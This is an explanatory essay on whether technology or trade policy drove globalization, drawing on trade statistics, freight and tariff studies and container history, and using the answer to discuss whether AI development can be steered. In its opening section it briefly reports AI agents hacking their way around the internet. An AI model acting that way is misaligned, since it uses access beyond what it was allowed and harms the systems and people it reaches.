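# Did technology or trade policy drive globalization, and what does the answer show about steering AI?

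## The claim about containers, broadband and AI

Economic globalization is the growth of international trade in goods and services relative to output, and the spread of production across several countries. It has been under way since the mid-nineteenth century, with one long reversal. Some writers explain it mainly by technology that lowered the cost of transport and communication, from steamships and telegraph cables to the shipping container and the internet. Others put more weight on trade policy, meaning the rules governments set specifically for trade, such as tariffs (taxes on imports), quotas and trade agreements.

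This old dispute entered the debate about artificial intelligence in September 2026, when Michael Froman (2026) compared AI with globalization in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*. He wrote that globalization owed much more to the shipping container and broadband than to trade policy. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, and was US Trade Representative, the official who negotiates the country's trade agreements, under President Obama.

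### Froman's comparison

The article appeared on 18 September, days after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the leading AI companies to pace their development of the most capable models. Froman thought no other AI news since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had dominated the headlines as much. He also pointed to researchers' talk of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe and to recent cases of AI agents hacking their way around the internet. Three days before Froman's article, his colleague Connor Martin had discussed the same alarm in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, along with the competing incentives in the industry that could make a slowdown unlikely.

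All this felt familiar to Froman. He wrote that globalization and AI both bring fear of large job losses. Promoters of free trade kept promising that it was good for the American economy as a whole, but people who saw local jobs move abroad remained unconvinced. Some promoters of AI promise an economy so productive that work becomes unnecessary. Froman doubted that this appeals to many people, since they draw meaning and purpose from their work.

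Froman saw a similar problem in who gains. Globalization lowered prices for all Americans, but shoppers did not notice the cause, though they did notice the profits of large firms and investors. The timing may be worse with AI, because trillions of dollars of investment are already enriching a small number of people and companies, while the general rise in productivity could be years or decades away. He allowed that the country as a whole may well end up richer, but worried that public support would not last until then if people believe that only a few benefit.

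The next parallel is a loss of agency. Under globalization, familiar local suppliers gave way to long supply chains, with decisions made by distant strangers. Froman thinks AI takes this further because a large language model produces its answers from billions or trillions of internal numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a set of instructions.

The last parallel between globalization and AI is a "sense of inevitability". Froman wrote that the emergence of globalization "had a lot more to do with" the container and broadband "than it did with any trade policy". In his account, the container let firms disperse their supply chains around the world, and broadband did the same for services. He added that economic incentives to pursue efficiency are only now being balanced against national security and resilience. He saw something similar in AI, where the drive for productivity,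 the speed of improvement and the prospect of recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems without a human involved) all add to the feeling that nobody can stop it.

Froman had said something close to this ten years before, in June 2016, while he was still in office and trying to win support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries. In *Remarks by Ambassador Michael Froman at the Cato Institute Forum*, Froman (2016) said that nobody gets to vote on technology, and that nobody really gets to vote on globalization either. His list of causes was longer then, and included not only containers and broadband but also the political decisions that opened formerly closed economies such as China and Eastern Europe. He also said that trade agreements "allow us to shape globalization to our advantage", and he blamed the American tariff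 act of 1930 for making the Great Depression worse. So in 2016 he believed that globalization was a fact, and that trade policy could still improve its terms or do great harm. His later view of President Trump's tariffs is consistent with that. Foreign Affairs' *The World That Tariffs Will Make* (2025) quotes him as writing of the old trade order that "the damage is done".

### Other accounts of what drives globalization

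Others have made claims similar to Froman's. The historian Harold James said in a 2025 podcast of the Brussels think tank ECIPE that transformative technologies "really do drive globalisation", and named the steam engine in the mid-nineteenth century and the container in the 1970s. The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote in *Is Globalization Over?* (2023) that technological changes that reduce the importance of distance largely drive globalization, and that this will not change. His one exception was a major war between the United States and Russia or China, which could set back economic globalization as the First World War had done. Nye also defined globalization more broadly than economists usually do, as any growth of interdependence between continents. His definition includes the spread of disease and the effects of climate change, and those would continue whatever happened to trade.

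The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, runs a project called Defending Globalization. Its launch statement describes government action as "only part of globalization's story" and gives the shipping container some of the credit. A follow-up essay in 2024 was blunter: "There is no on or off switch for a politician to flip." Unlike Nye, Cato gives the main role to ordinary people who want to buy and sell, with technology and the removal of tariffs only making that easier. The essay grants that tariff cuts and trade agreements helped, but treats them as governments no longer interfering with something people would do anyway. On this view, policy deserves little credit for the growth of trade but can still do a lot to obstruct it.

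In *Outside the Box*, Marc Levinson, a historian of the shipping container, attributes modern international supply chains to steep falls in the cost of shipping, communications and computing. But he describes these chains as one stage in nearly two centuries of globalization, which included reversals. The First World War abruptly reversed the growth of foreign lending and investment, many countries raised import barriers during the Depression, and the Second World War cut economic ties between countries that had been close. Levinson expects the next stage to involve more trade in ideas and services and less in goods shipped in containers.

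### The argument in four steps

If one takes the talk of inevitability literally, the comparison between globalization and AI leads to an argument of this kind:

1. Technology did more than trade policy to bring about globalization.
2. Governments therefore could not have chosen otherwise.
3. The same kind of forces now drives AI.
4. Governance therefore cannot steer AI.

Froman asserts the opening claim about containers and broadband, but it would be unfair to attribute the whole chain to him. He reports a *sense* that AI is inevitable, which describes how people feel and leaves open whether they are right. He also presents his article as covering how globalization and AI differ as well as how they are alike, and in 2016 he plainly thought that governments could shape globalization.

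The steps also need different kinds of support. Whether technology did more than trade policy is a question of measurement, which economists have tried to answer with trade statistics. The claim that governments had no choice is about what could have happened instead, so statistics alone can't settle it. The lesson applies to AI only if AI resembles globalization in the ways that made globalization hard to steer. The conclusion about governance depends on what "steering" means.

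### Terms and methods

A *trade cost* is anything that makes selling abroad more expensive than selling at home. Freight and tariffs are the obvious examples, but delay, currency risk and a lack of information about foreign buyers also count. Technology and policy both affect trade by changing these costs. Cutting freight by two dollars has the same effect on the price a foreign customer pays as cutting the tariff by two dollars.

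Economists usually relate trade to trade cost with the *gravity equation*, which takes its name from its likeness to Newton's law. Trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the trade cost between them. In a simple version:

trade from A to B = (output of A × output of B ÷ world output) × a factor that shrinks as the trade cost rises

If every economy doubles in size and nothing else changes, trade doubles too, and its share of output stays the same. General economic growth therefore cannot explain a rising share in this version of the equation. The share rises only if the trade cost falls or economies become more equal in size. For example, in a world of two countries with no trade cost, if one country produces 90 percent of world output and the other 10 percent, the equation puts total exports at 18 percent of world output. If each produces half, exports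 are 50 percent.

A *decomposition* divides the growth of trade among its causes. The researcher measures how much tariffs, freight rates and incomes changed over a period, estimates how strongly trade responds to each (often with a gravity equation), and multiplies the two. This gives each cause a share of the growth, usually with a remainder that none of them explains.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened had one cause been absent, and it can suggest a very different role for that cause than a decomposition does. Suppose a shirt costs 10 dollars to make abroad, plus 3 dollars for freight and a 3 dollar tariff, while local makers charge 13 dollars. At 16 dollars, nobody imports it. If either freight or the tariff falls to 1 dollar and the other stays the same, the shirt costs 14 dollars and still does not sell. If both fall to 1 dollar, it costs 12 dollars and trade begins. A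 decomposition by cost would give each cause half the credit, but the counterfactuals show that there would be no trade if either cut were missing.

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies can only adapt to it. This is a much stronger claim than that technology matters a great deal. Someone can believe that the container did more for trade than any tariff cut and still think that people could have adopted it later, differently or not at all. Paul Krugman (2023) concluded in *Technology and Globalization in the Very Long Run* that technological progress can sometimes reduce trade. Levinson mentions that this might happen through automation, which reduces labor's share of a factory's costs and therefore the advantage of producing in a low-wage country.

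Froman compares technology with *trade policy*, such as a tariff on steel. *Public policy* is broader and includes publicly funded harbors, standard container sizes and regulation of trucking rates, which can all change the cost of trade without appearing in any trade agreement. A finding that trade policy did less than technology would therefore not settle how much governments did by these other means.

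Policy might decide whether a technology spreads at all, or it might only alter the pace at which it spreads, the form it takes, or the distribution of gains and losses. Amodei's appeal is about pace. When Froman spoke in 2016 of shaping globalization through trade agreements, he meant its form, and much of his later unease about AI concerns distribution. A government with no power over whether a technology arrives may still have a good deal of power over pace, form and distribution.

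### Trade as a share of output since 1850

The question is why trade grew relative to output over the long run. Krugman (1995) observed that journalists tended to credit technology, while economists mostly credited politics. His paper, *Growing World Trade*, gave the following estimates from World Bank data, which cover merchandise (goods but not services).

| Year | World merchandise exports, percent of output |
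|---|---|
| 1850 | 5.1 (OECD countries only) |
| 1880 | 9.8 (OECD countries only) |
| 1913 | 11.9 (OECD countries only) |
| 1950 | 7.1 |
| 1973 | 11.7 |
| 1985 | 14.5 |
| 1993 | 17.1 |

The share more than doubled between 1850 and 1913, fell by about two fifths by 1950, and passed its old peak only after 1973. The figures up to 1913 cover only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while the later ones cover the world, so part of the drop after 1913 could in principle come from that change. But Krugman also gave figures for single countries, and these fell too. Measured as the average of goods exports and imports, Britain's trade fell from 27.7 percent of output in 1913 to 13.1 percent in 1950, Germany's from 19.9 to 9.8, and America's from 3.9 to 2.9.

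Sources differ on when world trade recovered. Krugman dated the recovery to the mid-1970s. Nye wrote that trade and investment were back at their 1914 levels in the 1960s, but didn't give a measure. Both could be right, because the amount of trade can return to an old level well before its share of a growing world output does.

The later part of the series also includes a kind of trade that hardly existed in 1913. Krugman contrasted the Ford plant at River Rouge in the 1930s, which took in coke and iron ore and turned out finished cars, with a notebook computer of the 1990s, which had an American processor and a Japanese screen and was assembled in a low-wage country. Economists call this *vertical specialization*. Firms split the making of one product into stages in different countries, and the parts cross borders several times. This raises export figures because the value of a part is counted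 each time it crosses a border. If a firm exports a part for 50 dollars, and a second country adds 50 dollars of work and exports the product for 100, the statistics record 150 dollars of exports but only 100 dollars of output. This is how Singapore could export 174 percent of its national output in 1990, and Hong Kong 144 percent. As far as Krugman could tell, no country had exceeded 50 percent in 1913. He admitted, however, that there was little hard statistical evidence at the time of how far firms had split up production.

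World trade has grown more slowly than output since 2008–2009, after two decades of growing faster (Goldberg and Reed, 2023). In *& We Are Live Over at the "Milken Review"*, the economist Brad DeLong gave a "quick-and-dirty index of globalization" that stood at 60 percent in 2008, fell to 52 percent at the height of the pandemic and then recovered to 63. His index is on a different scale from Krugman's series, so the two can't be joined directly, but it too has moved very little since 2008 apart from the pandemic. The Cato Institute's *Globalization Isn’t Going Anywhere* accepts that goods trade may have reached a plateau, at a historically high level, but points to continued growth in services and digital trade, which a series of merchandise exports does not measure.

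## Steamships, telegraphs and tariffs, 1870 to 1939

Between 1870 and 1913 trade grew much faster than output, while moving goods and news became far cheaper. Steamships did not depend on the wind, so voyages became shorter and more regular, and one ship could make more trips in a year. Railways carried grain and cotton from far inland to ports. The Suez Canal and the first railway across the United States opened in 1869, three years after engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable under the Atlantic.

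Freight was a large part of the price of bulky goods in 1870, but a smaller part by 1914. Shipping wheat across the North Atlantic added 41 percent to its cost in 1870 and 22 percent in 1914. For rice shipped from Burma to Europe, the addition fell from 74 percent to 18 percent. Shah Mohammed and Williamson confirmed the steep fall in freight rates before the First World War in *Freight Rates and Productivity Gains in British Tramp Shipping 1869-1950* (2004).

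Freight rates fell by half on average between 1870 and 1913 and trade grew by 400 percent, but it is unclear how much of that growth cheaper shipping explains. Jacks and Pendakur (2010), in *Global Trade and the Maritime Transport Revolution*, found no evidence that it was the main cause. More trade can also lower freight rates, because busy routes justify bigger ships and better ports. When they allowed for this, the strongest causes were income growth and income convergence, in which poorer economies caught up with richer ones. Of the two, only convergence raises trade's share of output in the simple gravity equation.

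### The telegraph and the cotton trade

The effect of the telegraph is easier to isolate, because the Atlantic cable cut the delay in news almost overnight. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018) studies the cable's effect on trade in cotton, which made up more than half of American exports at the time. Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the mills, so they had to buy before they knew the selling price. Until the cable opened in July 1866, their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship and was about ten days old.

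In late September 1865, for example, demand from the mills rose and the Liverpool price of cotton jumped from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. Merchants in New York had no reason to send more until the news reached them on 9 October. The New York price then rose at once, and exports rose too.

Steinwender used newspapers in both cities to collect daily prices, shipments and the age of the latest news. The data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after. Nobody could have planned around the opening date, because four earlier attempts over almost ten years had failed to produce a lasting connection, and the speed of the fifth depended on the weather.

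| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the latest news | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The price gap fell by 35 percent, and its variance, a measure of its day-to-day swings, fell by 93 percent. Exports rose by 37 percent. Steinwender calculated that the smaller gap was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of about 7 percent, and that the efficiency gain equaled 8 percent of the value of the exports. About three quarters of that gain came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it.

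The American Civil War had ended three months before the data begin, so a recovering cotton supply might explain the results instead. Steinwender's findings held up when she adjusted for supply and freight charges. She also studied delays in the news, which happened when bad weather slowed ships before the cable opened and when the cable broke afterwards. The price gap again had larger swings when the news was older, although this estimate is less precise than the comparison of the two years.

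The telegraph may not have done as much for trade in general. Bottomley and Varian (2024), in *Information costs and trade*, compiled the years in which telegraph links opened around the world and compared them with British exports from 1849 to 1890. They found no statistically significant effect outside the British Empire and argued that earlier estimates were implausibly high. However, Cotterlaz and Fize (2021), in *Information in the First Globalization*, linked coverage by global news agencies to 30 percent more growth in trade between two countries, separately from the effect of cheaper communication. The effect of faster news may have depended partly on the goods. Cotton came in standard grades with a public price every day, so a merchant could act on that price at once. Such news was probably worth less to someone selling machinery or patterned cloth.

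### Why trade grew despite tariffs

Germany turned to protection in 1879, and other countries also raised tariffs. The American McKinley Tariff of 1890 set an average rate of about 50 percent. In a 2025 article discussed on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the historian Marc-William Palen describes rapid growth of trade despite "ever-higher tariff walls" in the United States, Germany, Russia, France and Japan. According to the blog, steamships, cables, canals and railways had increased the gains from trade so much that only extreme political resistance could have reversed the trend.

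This is a fair description of some countries, but not of the world average. Estevadeordal, Frantz and Taylor (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of World Trade, 1870–1939*, measured tariffs as customs revenue divided by the value of imports. For the 35 countries with data, weighted by trade, the average was 12 percent in 1870, 13 percent in 1900 and 11 percent in 1913, so there was no large rise in the average tariff to hold back trade.

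Part of the reason is that many tariffs were fixed sums of money. A duty of 10 cents on a good worth one dollar is a 10 percent tariff, but if the price doubles, it is only 5 percent. Rising prices after 1900 reduced these tariffs as a percentage of price without any government deciding to cut them. Falling prices have the opposite effect.

Tariffs that stay the same can still hold trade back. Estevadeordal and colleagues estimated that world trade in 1913 would have been about a third higher with no tariffs. A decomposition does not show this effect because it only divides up the *change* in trade, so it attributes nothing to a tariff that did not change. Trade policy could therefore have had a large effect throughout the period, despite the finding that tariffs contributed almost nothing to the boom before 1914.

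Governments also influenced trade by means other than tariffs. In the same study, two countries with a colonial relationship traded roughly 500 percent more than otherwise similar pairs. European powers saw colonies partly as a way to secure preferential trade, and the new ships and cables also served that purpose.

### Inferring trade costs from trade

Freight and tariffs left records, but many other obstacles to trade did not. Jacks, Meissner and Novy (2008), in *Trade Costs, 1870–2000*, therefore worked backwards. They compared how much two countries sold to each other with how much each sold at home, and calculated how large the trade cost must have been to produce that pattern:

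cost = ((x_ii × x_jj) ÷ (x_ij × x_ji))^(1 ÷ (2(s − 1))) − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- x_ii and x_jj are the sales of countries i and j within their own borders.
- x_ij is exports from i to j, and x_ji is exports from j to i.
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries when one becomes dearer. It must be greater than 1.

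The formula comes from the gravity equation, which applies to home sales as well as exports, with the cost of selling at home in place of the cost of selling abroad. Dividing home sales by exports cancels the countries' sizes and each country's average barriers against the rest of the world. This leaves the ratio of the cost of selling abroad to the cost of selling at home, raised to a power that depends on s. The exponent in the formula undoes that power and averages the two directions of trade. Subtracting 1 turns a ratio such as 1.93 into a trade cost of 93 percent.

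Suppose two countries each sell 1,000 at home and export 10 to each other, and s is 8. The ratio is then 1,000,000 ÷ 100, or 10,000. Raising it to the power 1 ÷ 14 gives about 1.93, and subtracting 1 gives an implied trade cost of about 93 percent. This is equivalent to each country charging a 93 percent tariff on the other's goods, with no other barriers to trade. If exports double to 20 each way while home sales stay the same, the ratio falls to 2,500 and the cost to about 75 percent. If exports fall to zero, the cost becomes infinite.

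The level of the cost depends heavily on s. With s at 6, the two costs in the example are 151 and 119 percent, and with s at 10 they are 67 and 54 percent. The relative change is much steadier, a fall of about a fifth in each case, so Jacks and colleagues put more weight on changes over time than on levels.

The main limitation is that the formula does not identify why trade costs changed. Anything that reduces trade between countries relative to their domestic sales appears as a higher trade cost, whether it is a tariff, a shipping strike or a shortage of credit. The estimates therefore combine the effects of technology and policy.

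### Two booms and a bust

Jacks and colleagues applied the method to trade between the United States, Britain, France and 18 of their partners. The table gives averages over 51 pairs of countries. In each row the contributions of output and trade costs add up to the growth of trade.

| Period | Growth of trade, percent | From output growth | From changed trade costs | Change in the trade cost itself |
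|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 400.4 | 176.4 | 224.0 | −23 percent |
| 1921–1939 | −13.1 | 89.3 | −102.4 | +10 percent |
| 1950–2000 | 471.3 | 314.6 | 156.7 | −16 percent |

The calculation uses logarithms so that the parts add up. Rising trade costs can therefore subtract more than 100 percent, which would be impossible with ordinary percentages.

Lower trade costs explain about 55 percent of the growth in the amount of trade before 1914 and 33 percent after 1950. When trade is measured relative to output, the part due to output mostly drops out, and in this method nearly all of what remains is due to trade costs. The 33 percent therefore doesn't show that trade costs played only a minor part in globalization after 1950.

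In *Trade Booms, Trade Busts, and Trade Costs*, a larger study of 130 country pairs, Jacks, Meissner and Novy (2009) found similar shares, about 60 percent before 1914 and 31 percent after 1950. They thought this suggested that the steamship, the telegraph and refrigeration may have mattered more than the container did later. This is an interpretation, because their method does not measure the effect of each invention separately.

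Trade costs fell for many reasons before 1914, as the regional figures show. They fell by 50 percent between Europe and Asia or Oceania, against 21 percent within Europe. Better ships and cables would help long routes most, but Jacks and colleagues also mention Japan's reforms and the consolidation of European empires. In Europe a substantial part of the fall came in the 1870s, when freight rates and tariffs were both falling and more countries were joining the gold standard. After that, freight rates fell more slowly and tariffs began to rise. Technology and policy had moved in the same direction, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

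The years between the wars are more revealing. Output growth alone would have raised trade by 89 percent from 1921 to 1939, yet trade fell by 13 percent. France's trade fell by 51 percent, while Britain's and America's hardly changed. In the larger sample, trade overall did not change, but output growth alone would have raised it by 88 percent, so the shortfall is about as large.

Trade costs fell slightly during the 1920s, then rose by 18 percentage points between 1929 and 1932 (21 in the larger sample). They eased after that but were still above their 1921 level when the Second World War began.

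The collapse of trade after 1929 is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that technology makes globalization inevitable. Steamships were still available and cables still carried prices across the Atlantic, but these inventions were not enough to keep trade growing relative to output. Jacks and colleagues concluded in 2008 that trade policy played a critical role in the collapse, and that the end of the gold standard perhaps did too. But their measure combines all the obstacles to trade, so it can't show how much of the collapse was due to tariffs.

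### Gold, freight and tariffs

Estevadeordal and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They used a gravity equation to estimate how strongly trade between countries responded to distance, tariffs and membership of the gold standard. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed weight of gold, which also fixed the exchange rates between members. Two members traded about 42 percent more with each other than they otherwise would have. The researchers then asked how much trade there would have been in other years if the gold standard, tariffs or sea freight rates had been the same as in 1913.

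Their measure of trade is the sum of exports and imports, so it is about twice as high as a series of exports alone. It rose from 11 percent of output in 1870 to 22 percent in 1913, then fell to 15 percent in 1929 and 9 percent in 1938. The next table converts their estimates into percentages. The effects multiply rather than add.

| Cause | Effect on trade relative to output, 1870 to 1913 | 1913 to 1929 | 1913 to 1938 |
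|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | +35% | +2% | −27% |
| Tariffs | 0% | −5% | −18% |
| Sea freight | +35% | −17% | −39% |
| Relative size of economies | +27% | −6% | −7% |
| Unexplained | −12% | −12% | +23% |
| Total | +101% | −33% | −59% |

Tariffs did more damage to trade in the 1930s than before, but less than the end of the gold standard or higher shipping costs. A good part of the decline in trade had already happened by 1929, before the Depression. That year, most countries were back on the gold standard and the average tariff was 13 percent, only slightly above its 1913 level.

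The most surprising result is that sea freight was more expensive in 1938 than in 1870, even though the ships had not got worse. After adjustment for consumer prices, freight rates fell by a fifth between 1870 and 1913, then rose by 38 percent by 1938. Estevadeordal and colleagues give several reasons for the rise. Productivity was growing faster in other industries, such as car making, which pushed up the wages that shipowners had to pay. Dockworkers' strikes also raised wages. Shipping cartels fixed prices, and several governments probably made this easier by protecting their merchant fleets from foreign competition. So the ships' effect on trade depended on how people organized and regulated their use.

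These freight figures have weaknesses. They come from British tramp ships, which carried cargo wherever it was needed rather than on fixed routes. The last years of the series are extrapolated from the 1930–1936 trend. Estevadeordal and colleagues had no comparable series for transport over land, so they counted the effect only for routes where goods must have gone by sea, which carried a little over half of world trade.

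The tariff estimate is even less certain, with a statistical range from almost no effect to about twice the central figure. The summary figures imply that trade in 1938 would have been 22 percent higher with the tariffs of 1913, but elsewhere in the same paper the estimate for the 1930s is about 50 percent on average. Customs revenue is also a poor measure of severe protection, because bans and tariffs high enough to stop imports bring in no revenue. The figures leave out quotas too. This suggests that 18 percent is more likely to understate the effect of trade policy than to overstate it.

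The gold standard might have mattered less than the table implies. In their 2008 study, Jacks and colleagues found that fixed exchange rates lowered trade costs only slightly, while tariffs mattered about as much as distance. The model of Estevadeordal and colleagues also fits the Depression rather badly. The causes it includes would together have cut trade relative to output by about 56 percent between 1929 and 1938, but the actual fall was about 38 percent. At least one of the estimated effects must be too large, or something else supported trade.

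Even so, the table makes it hard to explain the collapse as trade policy simply outweighing technology. Estevadeordal and colleagues concluded that protectionism alone, even as severe as in the 1930s, would not seriously undermine trade. But governments also decided to leave the gold standard and to protect merchant fleets, and neither decision was a tariff or a trade agreement. If one counts all public policy, governments were responsible for a much larger part of the collapse than the tariff row shows.

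### Did the slump cause the protection?

A further objection is that governments may have had little choice. Many people at the time blamed trade barriers for the decline in trade but also thought they were inevitable in a depression. Earlier history gives this some support. Germany turned to protection in 1879, during the long slump of 1873–1896, when falling prices squeezed exporters and free trade lost favor in much of the industrial world. If slumps reliably produce tariffs, then tariffs are one way that slumps reduce trade, not an independent cause of the decline.

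A slump can also reduce trade without any new barrier. People postpone buying cars and machinery more readily than they stop paying rent or seeing a doctor, and cars and machinery are much easier to trade. Jacks and colleagues estimated home sales as total output, including services, minus exports, so their formula shows a higher trade cost when spending on goods falls faster than spending on services, even if no tariff has changed. This could explain some of the jump in their estimates between 1929 and 1932. Tight commercial credit, which they list among the causes, was also partly a result of the slump.

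Trade barriers may in turn have made the slump worse. Jacks and colleagues assumed that trade costs did not affect output growth, though they called this an open question. If the assumption is wrong, some of what they attribute to weak output was really due to trade costs. Neither decomposition can show whether the slump or the trade barriers came first.

Comparing countries is more helpful, because the slump was worldwide but responses to it differed. Estevadeordal and colleagues cite earlier work by Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin on the countries that stayed on gold in the 1930s. Their currencies became increasingly overvalued, which made imports cheap and exports expensive, and they restricted trade in response. The restrictions cancelled out whatever these countries had gained from stable exchange rates with each other. How much protection a country adopted therefore depended partly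 on whether it had stayed on gold, so gold and tariffs were not really separate causes, although the table has to treat them that way.

Some protection came before the Depression. While trade costs were falling in most of the world, those within North America rose by 8 percent up to 1929, which Jacks and colleagues attribute to the adversarial trade policies of Canada and the United States. After 1929, the increases in trade costs ranged from 18 percentage points within Europe to 35 within the Americas. From 1921 to 1939, the Americas' trade with Europe fell by 45 percent, while their trade with Asia or Oceania grew by 48 percent. The Depression made protection much more likely, but it did not determine how far each government went or which trading partners it shut out.

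## How the shipping container spread, 1956 to 1983

Dockworkers' wages and strikes helped keep sea freight expensive between the wars, and in the early 1950s crews still loaded most cargo by hand. *Containerization* replaced this work with standard steel boxes that move unopened between ships, trains and trucks. It began in the United States in 1956 and had reached most countries by 1983. Governments were involved from early on, but very little of what they did was trade policy.

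### A shipment before the container

A typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried around 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales. Levinson (2017), in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, describes how they were loaded. Workers moved each item from a truck or railcar into a warehouse. When the ship was ready, they took it to the dockside and stacked it on a pallet with other items, and a winch lifted the pallet into the hold. There, dockworkers emptied the pallet and stowed the items one by one. At the end of the voyage, the whole process was reversed. Sending goods across an ocean often cost 15 or even 20 percent of their value, so many goods were not worth trading.

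*Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) breaks down the cost of sending one truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, using figures from a 1964 study.

| Part of the journey | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Inland freight to the American port city | 14.3% |
| Local freight near the port | 4.0% |
| Port costs | 48.7% |
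| Ocean freight | 24.4% |
| Inland freight in Europe | 8.6% |

Halving the port costs would have saved as much as eliminating the charge for carrying the medicine across the Atlantic. These figures come from a single shipment of a valuable product, and the cost shares for coal or timber would have been quite different. But slow loading was expensive for all kinds of general cargo, because ships often spent two thirds of their productive time in port. Theft was also common, and people on the New York piers joked about dockworkers taking Scotch home.

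### What the box changed

Malcom McLean owned a large trucking company in North Carolina and worried about traffic jams on the coastal highways. He first planned for trucks to drive up a ramp and leave their trailers on a ship. But the wheels would have wasted a lot of space, so he decided to ship only the trailer bodies, which crews could stack. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 of them onto the *Ideal-X*, a converted wartime tanker. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where trucks were waiting to take the boxes to local factories and warehouses.

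American, British and French railways had tried putting cargo in boxes before the Second World War, but they had no suitable cranes and the unions resisted changes to dock work. McLean redesigned the cranes, ships and terminals around the box. The first crane built for containers began work in January 1959. It could load a 20-ton box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, which was more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. New ships had vertical slots to hold the boxes in stacks. Once the crane had emptied the first slot, it could take a box ashore and bring another aboard on the way back.

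A factory could now fill and seal a container, and nobody had to handle the goods again until the customer opened it. This eliminated as many as a dozen handlings. Ships also spent less time in port, which made bigger ships worthwhile. Because trains could carry the containers far inland, shipping lines no longer needed to call at every port that had factories nearby.

Before spending large sums on container ports, the British government asked the consultants McKinsey to study the costs and benefits. McKinsey reported in 1967. Five years later, it compared the last year before containers with the early years of their use. Bernhofen and colleagues collected the main results, which cover Britain, Europe and the route to Australia.

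| | 1965 | 1970/71 |
|---|---|---|
| Dock labor productivity, tons per hour | 1.7 | 30 |
| Average ship size, thousand gross register tons | 8.4 | 19.7 |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance between Australia and Europe, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |
| Cost of capital tied up between Hamburg and Sydney, per ton | £2 | £1 |
| Journey between Europe and Australia | 70 days | 34 days |

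The saving on capital comes from the shorter journey. The average cargo was worth about £60 a ton. Assuming the money tied up in it could have earned 15 percent a year elsewhere, 70 days of waiting cost about £1.73 a ton and 34 days about £0.84. The table rounds these figures.

The figure for dock labor overstates the total saving because the new cranes, ships and terminals were very expensive. Bernhofen and colleagues found no reliable comparison of the full door-to-door cost before and after containerization. Economists also disagree about how much extra trade the container caused. The gains in speed and security are much clearer, but sea freight rates alone would not show them.

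By the early 1960s, regular container services ran from the American mainland to Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. Transatlantic services started in 1966. Of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied, 122 began handling containers at a port or railway terminal between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 still had no such facilities in 1990. Within a country, the change could be very quick. Bernhofen and colleagues measured Britain's container trade as a share of its trade in all goods that German engineers had judged suitable for containers in 1968. That share rose from 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973. Japan's rose from 20 percent in 1970 to over 80 percent by the end of the decade.

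The container's rapid spread came to seem inevitable only after firms and governments had taken the risk of investing in it. Many transport experts of the time expected it to serve only a small part of the market. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that it would help factories around New York sell to the South, and that transport costs would hardly matter to the New York region's clothing makers. Through the 1960s, forecasters assumed that existing trade would gradually move into containers, and didn't expect this to change what countries traded.

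### Agreeing on a size

Most of the people who negotiated the container standard worked for private companies, but governments influenced both the sizes they chose and the pressure on them to agree. By contrast, Consortium Standards Bulletin's *Thinking About Standards Inside of the Box* (2006) describes the standard as a voluntary achievement, reached "without any governmental action".

At first every company used the box that suited its own business. In the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the Standard* (2018), Levinson lists early lengths of 33 feet for McLean's first boxes, 24 feet for the Hawaiian line Matson, and 16 feet 8 inches for an Australian ship. The fittings that cranes used to lift the boxes also differed. Some companies preferred to have different boxes. The New York Central Railroad thought that its own container would stop customers from sending freight by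 the rival Pennsylvania Railroad.

The US Navy did not want to have to supply troops in a war using incompatible ships and containers. At its urging, American transport companies began talks on standards in 1958 through the American Standards Association, a private body. Egyedi's *The Standardized Container* shows how far road and rail rules had already narrowed their choice of dimensions. The width of 8 feet came from highway regulations. A proposal for lengths of 17 and 35 feet was based on the longest trailers that every state allowed, and the association's committee dropped it after several states raised their limit to 40 feet in 1959.

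In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board, which regulated American shipping, adopted a standard container height and width of 8 feet and lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. It announced that only containerships designed for these sizes could receive construction subsidies. This was a serious threat in an industry that had built few cargo ships without government money since the war.

Even so, the two pioneers, which were also the two largest operators, kept their own container sizes throughout the seven years the subsidy rule lasted. McLean's company, now called Sea-Land, used 35-foot boxes and Matson used 24-foot ones, and together they handled 70 percent of American container traffic in 1965. Darker (1968) reported in *Containerization the unfinished battle for agreed standards* that these two lengths still made up over 55 percent of containers in July 1967. Sea-Land executives told a House subcommittee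 that switching to 40 feet would cut the profit margin on a Puerto Rico service from 10.7 to 4.2 percent. McLean argued that the market should set standards. In March 1968 Congress took the companies' side, and the U.S. Code still forbids the government to prefer one carrier over another because of the size of its containers.

International talks on container sizes began in 1961 at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Much of continental Europe allowed trucks 2.5 meters wide, slightly more than 8 feet, and wanted containers to match. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept the extra width only if containers were no longer than 30 feet. The Europeans expected cargo to grow and thought they would need 40-foot containers, so they gave up the extra width. ISO adopted the main sizes in 1964.

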